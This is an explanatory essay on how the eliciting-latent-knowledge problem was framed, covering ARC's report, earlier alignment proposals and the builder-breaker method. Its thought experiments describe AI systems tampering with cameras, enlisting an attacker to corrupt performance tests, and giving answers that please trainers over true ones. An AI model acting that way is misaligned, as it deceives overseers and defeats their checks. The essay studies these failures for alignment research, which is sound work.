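# How the eliciting-latent-knowledge problem was framed and refined

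## What the problem asks, and the ideas needed to follow its history

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that the people overseeing it cannot observe or check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu named the problem and gave its standard description in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). ELK is part of AI alignment, which Christiano defined in an interview with Daniel Filan as an AI trying to do what its users want.

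The report came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that aims to align future machine learning systems with human interests. Paul Christiano founded ARC and is now its executive director. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, whose board he joined in 2026. Mark Xu does alignment research at ARC. According to her METR staff page, Ajeya Cotra held several roles at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) before joining METR, an evaluation group that began as part of ARC.

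Bridge inspection illustrates the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). A county uses an AI adviser to decide which bridges need repair. Engineers give it inspection photographs and a record of the vibrations from crossing lorries. One bridge looks fine in the photographs. The adviser correctly forecasts the bridge's vibrations for the next year, but only because its internal computation represents a crack inside a girder, where cameras can't reach. A solution to ELK would be a way to train the adviser so that it answers "no" when an engineer asks whether the bridge is sound.

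ELK requires the adviser to report what it believes about the bridge, even if that belief is wrong. If it had missed the crack and believed the bridge was sound, "yes" would be an honest mistake. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) explicitly distinguish a truthful answer, which matches the world, from an honest one, which matches what the system believes. In their terms, ELK requires a capable system that is honest.

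The problem becomes more serious once the county lets the adviser choose plans. Suppose the adviser compares thousands of repair plans and picks the one whose predicted photographs look best. Painting over the rust may score as well as welding the girder, and a wide enough search will find that plan even though nobody built the adviser to deceive. Christiano and colleagues make the same point with the SmartVault, an imaginary AI-run vault whose camera may keep showing a diamond after a thief has taken it. They think extra cameras are sensible but expect a sufficiently capable system to find plans that defeat those too. If the owners could ask the system whether the video shows what is really happening, they could reject a plan when the answer was "no", even if they never understood how the tampering worked.

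### Training, loss and generalization

Most current AI systems are neural networks, functions that use a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input (such as photographs and a question) into an output (such as an answer). Developers choose a loss, a formula that scores how bad an output is, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to lower it.

Suppose the adviser states a probability that a bridge is unsound, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. If the bridge is unsound, stating 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and stating 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30. Training uses gradient descent, which works out for each parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower the average loss over the training cases, then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. With θ for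 the parameters, L for the average loss and η for a small step size, each step replaces θ by θ − η∇L(θ). Training repeats this step many times.

Gradient descent adjusts a model using only its training loss. Developers do not choose the computation that lowers this loss, and they mostly cannot read it afterwards. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask for a training method that yields honest reports whatever form that computation takes.

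The score also covers only the training cases. A network's behaviour on new cases is called its generalization, and the loss may not determine it. Suppose the engineers train the adviser on 500 bridges whose defects all show up in photographs. One possible adviser reports its own estimate of the girder's condition. Another reports what it predicts an engineer would conclude from the photographs. They give identical answers on all 500 bridges, so they have identical loss, and gradient descent could arrive at either. Their answers differ on bridge 501, the one with the hidden crack. If the engineers mislabelled even a few of the 500 because a defect fooled them, the adviser that copies engineers has a lower loss than the honest one, because it reproduces their mistakes.

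### Latent variables and Bayes nets

A variable is a quantity that can take different values, such as the temperature or the state of a girder. Friedl and colleagues call a variable observable for a person or system that has immediate access to it when making a decision, and latent otherwise. The same variable can therefore be observable for one person and latent for another. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet stayed latent for all of them until Johann Gottfried Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846.

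In ELK, "latent" means hidden from the person asking the question. The AI may observe the fact directly, or it may only be better at inferring it. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that streams its laser range-finder readings to a human operator. The operator cannot interpret the readings, but the drone's AI uses them to judge the size and distance of objects. During training, developers can reward an answer only on the basis of something they observe, so no reward can depend directly on the crack in the girder.

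A Bayes net is a simple model of how someone reasons from what they observe to what they do not. It is a web of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities that state how each variable depends on those pointing to it. Three nodes are enough for the bridge, with invented numbers:

| Node | Arrow from | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Girder cracked | none | 10% of such bridges |
| Photographs show damage | Girder cracked | 50% if cracked, 0% if sound |
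| Odd vibrations | Girder cracked | 90% if cracked, 1% if sound |

Suppose an engineer sees only clean photographs. The probability that the girder is cracked and the photographs are clean is 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05, and the probability that it is sound and the photographs are clean is 0.90 × 1 = 0.90. The chance of a crack is therefore 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90), about 5%. The adviser can also interpret the vibration record, which is odd. Including this evidence changes the two probabilities to 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 and 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009, so the chance of a crack is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.009), about 83%. Working out the unobserved nodes from the observed ones is called inference.

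Christiano and colleagues model both the AI's reasoning and the human's as Bayes nets. They concede that a real neural network would be much messier, with shortcuts and rules of thumb. But they argue that a network could reason this way about at least some things, so a training method that fails on a Bayes net fails in a case it should handle.

The bridge example is easy in one respect, because the crack has its own node and an honest adviser only has to report its value. An AI's net might contain no such node. It might instead hold the stress at each of a million points in the steel, and "cracked" would then be some complicated function of those values that nobody has written down. ARC's announcement of the report, *ARC's first technical report*, described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

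### What a problem statement does

Theoretical work often has no experiment to settle a disagreement, so the statement of the problem has to help settle it by fixing what a solver may take as given, what counts as a solution and what counts as a failure. In the problem of trisecting an angle, for example, the solver has a compass and an unmarked straightedge. A solution is a procedure that divides any angle into three exactly equal parts in a finite number of steps, and one angle for which it doesn't work is enough to make it a failure. If a method works for 90 degrees but only comes close for 60, even its inventor has to agree that it has failed. The same precision allowed Pierre Wantzel to prove in 1837 that no such procedure exists. If the straightedge is allowed two marks, a procedure does exist, and the Greeks knew it.

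The goal "make the AI honest" specifies none of these things. Suppose a developer proposes to reward the bridge adviser for answers that a panel of engineers rates as candid, and a critic replies that sounding candid is different from being candid. They could argue for years about whether a machine can be honest at all, or whether leaving something out is a lie, and no fact about the adviser would settle the dispute.

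Under ELK, the same two people start from an ordinary method for training a capable model. A solution modifies the training so that the model also answers questions, with little extra computation and little loss of performance. A proposal fails if there is a plausible situation in which the model gives an answer that it clearly knows to be worse than another. The critic describes the adviser that reports what an engineer would conclude. It forecasts vibrations correctly because its computation accounts for the crack, yet it answers "sound". The developer may try to show that the training could never produce such an adviser. If he cannot, both can see that the proposal has failed and which adviser the next one has to rule out.

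Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no formal definition of "knows", and they rely on cases where nobody would seriously doubt that a model knows something. They also restrict themselves to straightforward questions with unambiguous answers. Stating the problem this way lets researchers set aside many issues that occupy others in the field, including the complexity of human values, the correct theory of decision-making and even the definition of honesty. This informal statement was enough to rule out proposals one at a time, but proving a theorem about a whole class of proposals requires more precision. Friedl and colleagues, who wanted such a theorem, complain that the field lacked a precise framework and supply definitions of both belief and honesty.

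### Dates

- **2017–2021:** Christiano leads alignment research at OpenAI.
- **Before December 2021:** Researchers propose debate, amplification and imitative generalization, all meant to extend what humans can judge.
- **December 2021:** ARC publishes the ELK report.
- **January–February 2022:** ARC offers prizes for ELK algorithms.
- **March 2022:** The Alignment Research Center announces awards totalling $274,000 after receiving 197 proposals.
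- **Later in 2022:** ARC releases a paper on formalizing the presumption of independence, a problem then central to its approach to ELK.
- **September 2024:** Xu posts ARC work on estimating the risk of rare failures in neural networks.
- **2025:** A recruitment notice, the Alignment Research Center's *Researcher (expression of interest)*, still refers applicants to the ELK report for ARC's high-level agenda.
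- **June 2026:** Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even with perfect feedback.

In December 2021, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" expressed hope that by the end of 2022 either the problem would be much closer to a solution or it would be clear what made it difficult. The formal impossibility result came from a different group, three and a half years after that date.

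### Whether people have to do this work first

Human theorists posed ELK after years of failed proposals. Whether an AI system could have posed the problem itself matters in practice if AI systems are to take over much of alignment research. Christiano and colleagues touch on this question in the report, though they leave it open. They argue that if finding better alignment methods becomes one of the most important tasks for AI systems, people should do more of that work in advance, because it shows whether the task is feasible and makes it easier to delegate to systems whose abilities are uneven and whose output needs close checking.

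*Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests that the difficulty might lie in conceptual alignment research, its term for work that people can't evaluate through experiments or formal methods. It is most hopeful about automating research that they can evaluate in those ways, and it proposes using large amounts of that research to help automate the conceptual kind. Posing ELK looks like conceptual work. Christiano and his co-authors could not have learned from an experiment that "what the model knows" was the right thing to ask about, and no proof checker can certify that a problem statement captures the danger people were worried about. Once the problem was stated, however, others could turn part of it into mathematics and prove something about it.

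An AI system might well produce a hundred candidate statements in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to pick out the good one. It is unclear whether that person would need to have spent years trying and failing to solve the problem, or would only need to read the finished text carefully.

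## The earlier alignment proposals and the failures that led to ELK

From 2018 to early 2021, Christiano and several colleagues proposed a series of methods for training AI systems that know more than their overseers. Each proposal fixed a failure in an earlier one but had a failure of its own. Christiano reviewed the series in *My research methodology*, posted on 22 March 2021. For each method, he tells a story in which training leads to egregious misalignment, by which he means that the AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. The stories are thought experiments, and he counts a story against a method if it is plausible, even if it is unlikely.

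### Rating predicted videos

The series starts from an ordinary training method with no safety measures, which Christiano described in a 2018 post called "An unaligned benchmark". It works as follows:

1. Developers train a predictor, a model that forecasts what a set of cameras will show if the AI takes certain actions.
2. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, and developers train another model to predict those ratings.
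3. When the AI is in use, it searches for a plan whose predicted video will get a high rating.

People can use this method without understanding the plans. Someone who can't design a dam can still watch a video of the valley ten years later and say whether she likes what she sees. The method resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards outputs that people rate highly. TIME names Christiano as one of the principal architects of that technique, so the first method he criticized was close to his own earlier work.

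Problems arise when the predictor models the world better than the people who rate its videos do. Some plans then give the AI influence in ways that the predictor models easily but no rater could see or follow. The AI can use that influence to tamper with the cameras so that they show a convincing fiction. A fiction doesn't have to obey the limits on real events, so it can look better than any future the AI could actually bring about. The search then selects the plan that produces the fiction, for the same reason that the bridge adviser might choose to paint over rust.

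Christiano checks whether the story still makes sense by filling in the details. In his example, a team asks the AI to design a new computing cluster. The AI's plan sets some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole the team can't recognize. It also sends an email that looks harmless but enlists an outside attacker, who later corrupts the tests that measure the cluster's performance. The predicted results are superb, and the raters prefer this plan to every honest design. Christiano thinks this kind of failure is pretty likely eventually, though far from certain, and might take a long time to appear. The story contradicted nothing he knew about the world, and that was enough for him to look for another method.

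Christiano called the flawed method a benchmark because he kept it as a standard of comparison. If it works well, someone will probably use it, and people using a safe method that performs much worse will be under pressure to give up on safety. In his interview with Filan, he makes a similar point about delegating work to AI systems, which people can't easily opt out of if nothing else gets things done as efficiently. A proposal therefore has to be competitive, meaning that it needs only a little more computation than the unaligned benchmark for similar performance. Christiano notes that it matters a great deal whether a safe method needs 1.01 times as much computation or 101 times as much, and that only experiments could determine the figure.

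### Giving the raters assistants

In the cluster story, nobody points out the security hole to the raters. Several proposals try to prevent this by training AI assistants to look for consequences that people would miss.

In iterated amplification, a person first trains a weak AI to answer small questions the way she would. She then splits harder questions into parts and gives each part to a copy of that AI. Developers train the next AI to reproduce the answers she reaches with these assistants, and copies of the new AI become her assistants in the next round. If she consults ten copies every time, an AI from the fifth round approximates the result of splitting one question into 10,000 small ones. The hope is that a person with such assistants always stays more capable than the AI in training, and so can judge its work.

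In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. The judge could not check a whole argument about the cluster, but each debater has a reason to direct her to the weakest step in its opponent's case, and she may be able to check that step. Recursive reward modelling uses human ratings, as the ordinary method does, but trains AI systems to help people produce them. Once people can rate the work of a simple assistant, that assistant helps them rate the work of a more capable one.

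The ELK report by Christiano and colleagues describes the idea behind all these proposals as training AI systems only on tasks that can be split repeatedly into subtasks, until people can judge the smallest ones directly. In the cluster example, one assistant could compare each configuration file with a list of known weaknesses, while another identified who would receive each email and why. A person could confirm each finding without understanding the whole plan. This works only if small, checkable steps can uncover everything that matters about the plan.

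### Knowledge that people cannot reach in small steps

Christiano argued in *Inaccessible Information* (3 June 2020) that some knowledge may be beyond the reach of such steps. His example is a model that predicts what Alice will say next. A developer can check each prediction against what Alice actually says. To predict well, the model may also represent what she is thinking, but the developer has no record of her thoughts to check that against.

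Christiano calls information accessible if people can check it using other accessible information. He also counts information as accessible if the simplest model that supplies something checkable also supplies that information. Rohin Shah illustrates this in the Alignment Newsletter with a model that learns to predict what will happen in a day and can then predict what will happen in a month. All other information is inaccessible. For example, the figures on a bank statement are accessible, but how much money the customer really has may not be. Hidden damage to a machine part may also be inaccessible, even though whether the machine will break tomorrow is accessible.

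The definition requires the model to be right about things nobody checks. One reader objected that people could not tell a correct answer about such things from a misleading one, so even correct information might be of little use to them. The objection makes the problem wider than Christiano's definition suggests, because it casts doubt on some of the information he classes as accessible.

In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, Alex Flint imagines a world where people have invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. They train a network on a few hundred days of observations of the planets, and it accurately predicts the planets' positions many days ahead. The predictions alone would not teach them why the planets move as they do.

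In Christiano's failure story for amplification and debate, an AI learns about the world from many videos. Gradient descent searches over possible models of physics and selects a good one, which may be a complicated mix of low-level physics and high-level abstractions. The model predicts what the cameras will record and also what happens off screen, such as what code is running on a computer that no camera shows. These predictions are valuable, and people have no close substitute for them.

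To justify the model to a human judge, an assistant would have to show why the model beat the alternatives. But the search that selected it was far more complex than anything the AI can do while answering a question, and it produced too many intermediate results for the network to store in its parameters. An assistant therefore cannot break the search into small parts, and a debater cannot take a judge through it step by step. Human intuition can be similarly hard to justify. An experienced programmer may feel sure that some code will be hard to maintain, but have little evidence except that her hunches about code have usually been right.

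This leaves people to choose between refusing to use the model, and falling behind competitors who use it, or relying on it, in which case the AI may find a plan where computers out of view eventually take over the cameras and show pleasing but false footage. Amplification cannot supply the facts that would expose such a plan.

Christiano argues that the first option would have serious drawbacks. He imagines a company that makes every decision by testing two versions and keeping whichever scores better on an easily measured quantity. Its code would become unmaintainable, it would use up its customers' goodwill, and it would make no progress in research, since the tests measure none of these things. People who direct AI systems only by what they can check would be in a similar position. An AI with a goal that is easy to specify, such as the total reward it receives over the next 50 years,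 could use everything it knows to pursue that goal. People, by contrast, need to know whether a plan leaves them better off, which depends on many facts they can't check.

### The answer that scores best

Developers might respond by training the model to answer questions about what it knows. They would reward it for correct answers to questions they can check, and for plausible and consistent answers to the rest. Christiano's objection to this comes closer to ELK than anything else in the essay. The training might produce a model that reports its own view of Alice's thoughts, but it might also produce what he calls the instrumental policy, which gives whatever answer it predicts will receive the lowest loss.

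If a model understands its training well enough, the instrumental policy scores at least as well as the honest one. It scores better wherever a false answer would satisfy the developers more than a true one, as when the bridge adviser reproduces engineers' mistakes.

The instrumental policy may also be simpler than the honest one. An honest model needs extra machinery to translate its picture of Alice's mind into language. The instrumental policy already predicts checkable facts, including what the trainer will accept, so it only has to replace the question about Alice with one about the trainer. Stricter checks would not remove this advantage as long as the model could predict their results.

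Christiano saw several possible solutions, none of them worked out in detail. The instrumental policy seems to waste computation, since it works out what is true and then works out what to say, and a training method might exploit that difference. If two models could not communicate, the truth might be the easiest answer for them to coordinate on, though he thought this scheme unlikely to work. Even a crude understanding of a model's internal computation might be enough to tell the two policies apart. He also acknowledged that the problem might never become serious, because people might be able to justify most interesting conclusions by deduction or find good measurable stand-ins for what they care about. He was sceptical of this over the long term.

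He still considered amplification by far the best concrete strategy to scale up, but he thought neither amplification nor debate was likely to be a complete solution on its own. As far as he could see, every other approach to alignment faced the same difficulty.

### Searching for a model that people can use

In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues briefly describe how he arrived at the problem. He started from the more ominous possibility that gradient descent might produce a "competent consequentialist", a model that skilfully chooses its actions for their consequences. If such an agent pursued goals that people did not share, its skill would make it dangerous. This led him to methods that try to learn what the agent knows instead of learning the agent itself. People could then use that knowledge to work out for themselves what a plan would do.

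Later in 2020 he proposed a method of this kind in the post "Learning the prior". Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with him at OpenAI, explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, which was online by 13 January 2021. Imitative generalization searches for a description of the world that people can understand, and scores each candidate partly by how well people predict the data when they use it. Ordinary training instead searches for whatever network predicts the data best.

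Imitative generalization was earlier called "learning the prior". A prior is how plausible someone finds a hypothesis before seeing the data. Networks have something similar, because they learn some patterns more readily than others. *notes on learning the prior* traces the proposal to Christiano's argument that fitting a network to data in the usual way is unsafe because it relies on the wrong prior. Imitative generalization uses the human prior instead.

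In Barnes's example, a set of dog photographs is labelled by breed, and every husky in it happens to be standing on snow. The developers want labels for a new set, in which some huskies are on grass, but the people they employ don't know what a husky looks like. A network could easily learn to label any photograph with a lot of white in its lower half as a husky. This rule fits the labelled photographs perfectly but fails on huskies standing on grass. Even people who had never heard of huskies would find it a very odd definition of a breed.

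Imitative generalization looks for the written instructions, z, that maximize

log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

where P(z) is how plausible people find the instructions in advance. For each photograph xᵢ with correct label yᵢ, P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability that a person following the instructions gives to that label. The sum covers all the labelled photographs.

Suppose there are 100 of them, 50 showing huskies on snow and 50 showing another breed on grass. A person without instructions has to guess, and gives each correct label a probability of 0.5. With either of the two rules below, she gives it 0.95. With natural logarithms and invented figures for plausibility, the scores are:

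| Instructions | Plausibility | Log prior | Fit to the labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | −69.3 | −69.3 |
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | 1 in 100 | −4.6 | −5.1 | −9.7 |
| A photograph with a white lower half shows a husky | 1 in 1,000,000 | −13.8 | −5.1 | −18.9 |

Adding a claim to the instructions lowers the log prior, because the claim might be false. The claim raises the total only if it improves the fit by more than it lowers the log prior. Both rules improve the fit by 64.2, which is far more than they lower the log prior. Since they fit the labels equally well, the description of the dog has the higher total because its human prior is higher.

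People then use the winning instructions to label some of the new photographs, and developers train a network to imitate their answers on the rest. Developers can't ask people about every possible set of instructions during the search, so two other networks learn to predict how plausible people would find a set and how they would label a photograph with its help. Barnes suggests collecting the training data by asking people to compare pairs of candidates, because they couldn't reasonably be expected to state the probabilities directly.

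Each network handles only cases like those it was trained on, so people judge how to generalize from snow to grass. Ideally, the final answers are those of someone who had studied all the labelled data and revised her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. This addresses the weakness of amplification because the search is limited to models people can read, so they no longer have to reconstruct how gradient descent arrived at one they can't.

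### What form the description should take

Barnes calls imitative generalization a research proposal rather than an algorithm, mainly because nobody knows what form z should take. z must capture everything a neural network could learn and still be understandable to people. A text containing all the knowledge of a vision network would be extremely long. Amplification or debate might help people navigate it, but it is unclear how any text could teach someone to predict protein folding. Text is also hard to search over with gradient descent, which needs quantities it can adjust in small steps.

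She therefore considers using a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. A blind person who had to identify the breeds would get little use from written instructions for processing an image pixel by pixel, but he could do the job with working detectors for floppy ears, tails and fluffy coats. He wouldn't need to know how the detectors worked, as long as the notes on them were true.

The labelled photographs cannot guarantee that the notes are true. If a note calls the snow detector a husky detector, predictions on those photographs are just as accurate. Barnes hopes that people would notice the mistake by examining the network. They might see that the supposed husky detector responded to snow rather than to ears, tail or coat, and judge the note implausible. Microscope AI relies on a similar hope. In that proposal, researchers train a network, use interpretability tools to study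 what it has learned, and apply that knowledge themselves without ever running the network as an agent. Barnes leaves open whether people could understand a large network well enough for either proposal to work.

### Why the best description may leave out what people care about

Christiano's March 2021 story describes a difficulty that would remain even if people could read every part of z. Suppose an AI learns to model the world in terms of atoms, and predicts everything larger, including human behaviour, by simulating those atoms. The data it has to predict, such as the pixels of a video, are stored in a computer whose atoms are part of the simulation. The AI can learn to read the data directly off the simulated computer, without having to learn anything else about how atoms relate to people, cameras or girders.

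Any description that lets people predict the video must contain all the low-level facts. People would also like it to specify which arrangements of atoms make up a cracked girder. But the low-level facts already predict the video, so adding this claim cannot improve the fit. Suppose the atomic model has a log prior of −200 and a fit of −5, for a total of −205. If people give the claim about girders a plausibility of 1 in 1,000, adding it lowers the total by 6.9, to −211.9, so the search would leave it out even if it is true.

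People could then use the description to predict every pixel without learning whether the camera showed what had really happened. Requiring z to include a translation into human terms would not be enough, because a true translation and a false one would fit the video equally well, as the true and false notes on the snow detector do. People could tell them apart only by judging which was more plausible, and they have little experience judging statements about huge numbers of atoms.

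Christiano then looked for contradictions in his story and found one. The AI gets its data by simulating the computer that stores them. If the AI runs on that same computer, it would have to simulate the machine in full detail, including the simulation in progress. No computer can do this, because keeping track of a single atom takes a great many atoms of hardware.

The difficulty remained because it had never depended on the AI modeling individual atoms. An AI would have to model some parts of the world roughly, at a high level, but its model could still be more fine-grained than anything people are familiar with. Christiano thought it more realistic that the model would be simpler than that but alien to people. For example, a bridge adviser could represent stresses instead of cracks without running an impossible simulation. If the stresses alone were enough to predict the vibrations, adding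 a statement that connected them to cracks would lower the log prior without changing the fit.

The repaired story assumes that human concepts add nothing to the AI's predictions. If thinking in terms of cracks were the most efficient way to predict vibrations, the search would tend to keep the concept. Christiano called his original story exotic and claimed only that it defeated the most obvious versions of imitative generalization, which he saw many ways to try to fix. But after further thought he concluded that a failure of this kind probably could happen.

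The story also weakened the case that the method would protect against the goal-seeking agent that had first worried Christiano. He and his colleagues consider an agent that cares about something simple in its own model, such as what its sensors record. People who had that model might confirm that the agent's plan would produce the recordings it wanted, but they still could not tell whether the plan endangered them, because the model would not describe the danger in terms they understood. Christiano now saw the most obvious core difficulty as matching the concepts in an AI's model with human ones, a problem the ELK report calls ontology identification.

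### Christiano's move to theory

Christiano had left OpenAI by the time he published this story. According to his personal page, *AI alignment*, he left in January 2021 and began leading ARC in March. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session held on 30 April and 1 May 2021, a participant asked whether there was a particular reason that several people had left OpenAI at about the same time. Christiano was hesitant to speak for the others, but said he had left largely because he wanted to work on more conceptual and theoretical issues in alignment.

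He had expected to return to such work at some point and thought OpenAI was not the best place for it. He would probably have moved sooner, but Geoffrey Irving's departure had left him in charge of the alignment team.

*My research methodology* explains why he starts with theory. Researchers can move quickly on paper because a single story about how a method fails can rule it out before anyone builds it. But he saw perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were forthcoming and only empirical work would matter, and he wanted both kinds of work to go on in parallel. Even if theorists found a very good algorithm, he expected that making it function in practice would take orders of magnitude more work than finding it.

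When Paul Christiano announced the Alignment Research Center (ARC), he was its only member. He thought there was a good chance that theoretical work would greatly improve alignment within a few years. His immediate task was to improve imitative generalization or find a replacement.

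## The working method: propose, then look for a counterexample

In *My research methodology*, Christiano turns the routine he had applied to human ratings, amplification and imitative generalization into a general procedure. He keeps several possible methods and failure stories in mind and chooses his next step based on their current state.

| State of play | Next step |
|---|---|
| He knows no failure story for a class of methods | Look for a story that defeats the whole class |
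| He can't find one | Fill in the details of the method, because a concrete method is easier to break |
| A precise method still has no failure story | Build it and see how it works in practice |
| Every known method looks doomed | Use the failure stories to design a new one |
| He can't think of a new one | Add detail to the stories and check whether they contradict themselves or known facts |
| The stories hold up and he still has no new method | Try to combine them into one story about why alignment might be impossible |

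A story defeats a method if it ends in egregious misalignment, or if it shows that the method is uncompetitive.

When a story turns out to be inconsistent, Christiano drops it and checks whether a repaired version still works, as he did with the AI that simulated atoms. If a story is consistent but conflicts with something he believes about the world, he can make that belief an explicit assumption and drop every story that violates it. His example is the "strategy-stealing" assumption, which includes the claim that an AI can fairly easily keep people safe and reasonably happy while it gains influence and keeps its options open. Anyone who accepts this can ignore stories in which protecting people leaves a careful AI hopelessly behind its rivals.

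One commenter wanted to use such assumptions much more freely and asked whether he could assume that an AI's predictive model was very unlikely to make a particular dangerous error. Christiano counts even unlikely failures as counterexamples, so allowing this would undermine the procedure by letting anyone rescue any method by assuming that its failure was rare.

### Where the search can end

Christiano would accept two outcomes. The first is a precise algorithm for which nobody can tell a plausible failure story. He expects the case for its safety to rest on convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to break it, rather than on a proof. Before anyone used it where a failure would be catastrophic, he would also want proofs of the key properties that can be proved, tests on inputs chosen to make it fail, and evaluations of versions trained under the least favourable conditions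 the safety arguments allow.

The second outcome is a hard case, a simple situation in which egregious misalignment seems inevitable, with an explanation of why. Christiano calls this a useful consolation prize because it could show which facts about real AI systems any working method would have to rely on.

A reader called Ofer suggested a possible counterexample to the many proposals that train helper models to make other models safe. Suppose that every model capable enough to help is also too capable for people to check unaided. The first useful helper could then be misaligned, with no trusted helper available to catch it. Ofer compared this with evolution, which went from the first mammal to humans apparently without producing any creature that was both useful enough and simple enough. The story applies to a very wide range of methods, but it doesn't explain why no suitable helper exists,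 as Christiano wants a hard case to do.

### The builder-breaker game

In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues divide the procedure between two roles. The builder proposes a way to train a reporter, an added part of the model that answers questions using the predictor's internal computation. The breaker tries to show how the training could produce a bad reporter. With the bridge adviser as the example, a round goes as follows:

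1. **The builder proposes a training strategy.** Developers train the reporter on bridges whose condition engineers are sure of, and hope that it will also answer honestly about the others.
2. **The breaker proposes a test case.** The adviser and the engineers both reason with Bayes nets, but their nets are different.
3. **The builder describes the reporter that the strategy should produce.** This is the direct translator, which puts the adviser's own picture of the girder into the engineers' terms.
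4. **The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.** This is the human simulator, which gives the answer an engineer would reach from the same photographs and records.
5. **The builder can dispute the scenario.** He may ask for more details and look for an inconsistency, or argue that training would produce the direct translator after all.

If the builder wins the dispute, the breaker looks for another test case. If the breaker wins, the builder has to propose another strategy, although Christiano and his co-authors often let the builder revise the description of the desired reporter first.

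A complete counterexample therefore has three parts: a test case, the intended behaviour and a bad behaviour. The test case needs only the details that could affect the result, which here are how the predictor works internally and how the people who label the training data reach their answers. The breaker can leave out other details, such as who is president in 2024. The bad reporter must do well in training, since gradient descent selects for training performance. It must also give an answer that is clearly wrong and that the model knows is wrong.

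The breaker can defeat a strategy by showing that the human simulator and the direct translator tie in training loss, without proving that training will select the human simulator. The builder must rule the human simulator out. Suppose the builder claims that people with AI assistants could learn everything the predictor knows at little extra cost. The breaker may describe a world in which they can't, and answer "no" each time the builder asks whether they could discover a fact by a particular experiment. The builder then has to show that those answers contradict one another, or give a general argument that people could learn everything the predictor knows.

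The breaker can't use just any counterexample, however. Christiano and his co-authors avoid cases such as a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana". They think ordinary regularizers (penalties that favour some models over others that fit the data equally well) would prevent that behaviour. The human simulator is a more serious candidate because it follows one consistent rule on every question.

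### Supplying detail on demand

Most rounds stay informal. The builder often starts with a general idea, such as labelling only the cases people are confident about, and the breaker tries to defeat every strategy based on it. If that is hard, the builder adds details to make the breaker's job easier. Usually both sides can see who will win before either has to be fully precise.

The builder and the breaker can argue informally, but both must be able to supply more detail if asked. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician who leaves a proof informal because she expects she could formalize it. If the breaker models human learning as changes to a Bayes net, the builder can point to an important feature of real learning that the model lacks and demand a test case that includes it. A counterexample that nobody can make precise is a sign that the players have relied too much on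 intuition.

Christiano admits that precision is harder to achieve here than in the study of algorithms. A computer scientist may begin with a vague hard case, such as a network made of two dense clusters joined by only two links. If anyone doubts that an algorithm fails on it, she can list every point and every link. Nobody can specify a whole world that completely. Christiano thinks the difference is usually one of degree, because he can often make the relevant parts of a story exact. If a story involves an AI that reasons by logical deduction, for example, he can specify its formal language and the order in which it searches for proofs.

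This rule is one of the method's best features because it lets researchers skip details without letting either side use the missing details to avoid scrutiny.

### Why the worst case

Most ideas for avoiding egregious misalignment depend on facts about what neural networks learn, how they generalize and how they change as they grow. Christiano wanted a method that would work whatever those facts turned out to be. This is a higher standard than working in practice, but he thought it could make research easier in some ways. Theorists can reject ideas quickly, use toy cases that are simple to reason about, and prepare for AI systems whose design nobody can yet foresee.

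The ELK report by Christiano and colleagues adds a reason based on timing. A strategy that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could work on human-level systems and fail soon afterwards. If progress were fast, researchers might have little warning or time to replace it. Current models may also be too weak to show the problem in experiments. The authors accept that some of the problems they study may never arise.

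One commenter on *My research methodology* described the logic by comparing it to a technique from computer science called counterexample-guided synthesis. The aim is to find a training strategy x that is safe in every plausible world y. Checking every strategy against every world would be hopeless, so the search alternates between two smaller problems:

1. Choose any x, and start an empty list of worlds.
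2. Look for a world y in which x is unsafe. If there is none, stop.
3. Add y to the list, choose a new x that is safe in every world on the list, and return to step 2.

Someone choosing a date for a dinner with 200 guests could work in the same way. She proposes a date and, after each objection, picks a new one that suits everyone who has objected so far. She may find a date that suits all 200 guests after hearing from only a handful.

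A breaker who runs out of ideas can't be sure that no counterexample exists, because there may be a world he didn't think of. One commenter pointed out that Christiano's standard was that nobody could *think of* a plausible failure, which is weaker than there being none. Christiano answered that the difference would matter only once he and his colleagues had an algorithm they couldn't break, which seemed a long way off. They would then ask why failure stories seemed impossible, and might find a strong argument for safety. That is a sensible order of work, but a strategy that survives the search for counterexamples still needs further study and may not be safe.

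Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy that survives at 25–50%. Later in the post, he defended the estimate as 50% and attributed it largely to a mix of optimistic intuitions that would not justify confidence. Ten years earlier, he would have given a much lower figure. He had since come to believe, among other things, that AI assistants could help people judge work beyond their own abilities. He was also encouraged that machine learning relies largely on simple algorithms that look good on paper and work well at scale.

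Christiano's main analogy is with mathematics and theoretical computer science, where researchers surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn why they can't. Even for P versus NP, the unsolved question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve, they have found results about why it is hard. Christiano acknowledges that alignment has a much less precise problem statement. This weakens the analogy considerably, since those fields owe much of their success to problems precise enough to settle. He also names feasibility as one of his biggest concerns about the method.

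By December 2021 he gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK could be solved in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change the overall picture. Neither these figures nor the earlier ones are based on a record of similar attempts, so they mainly show why he thought the work was worth trying.

### Whether the imagined models are too simple

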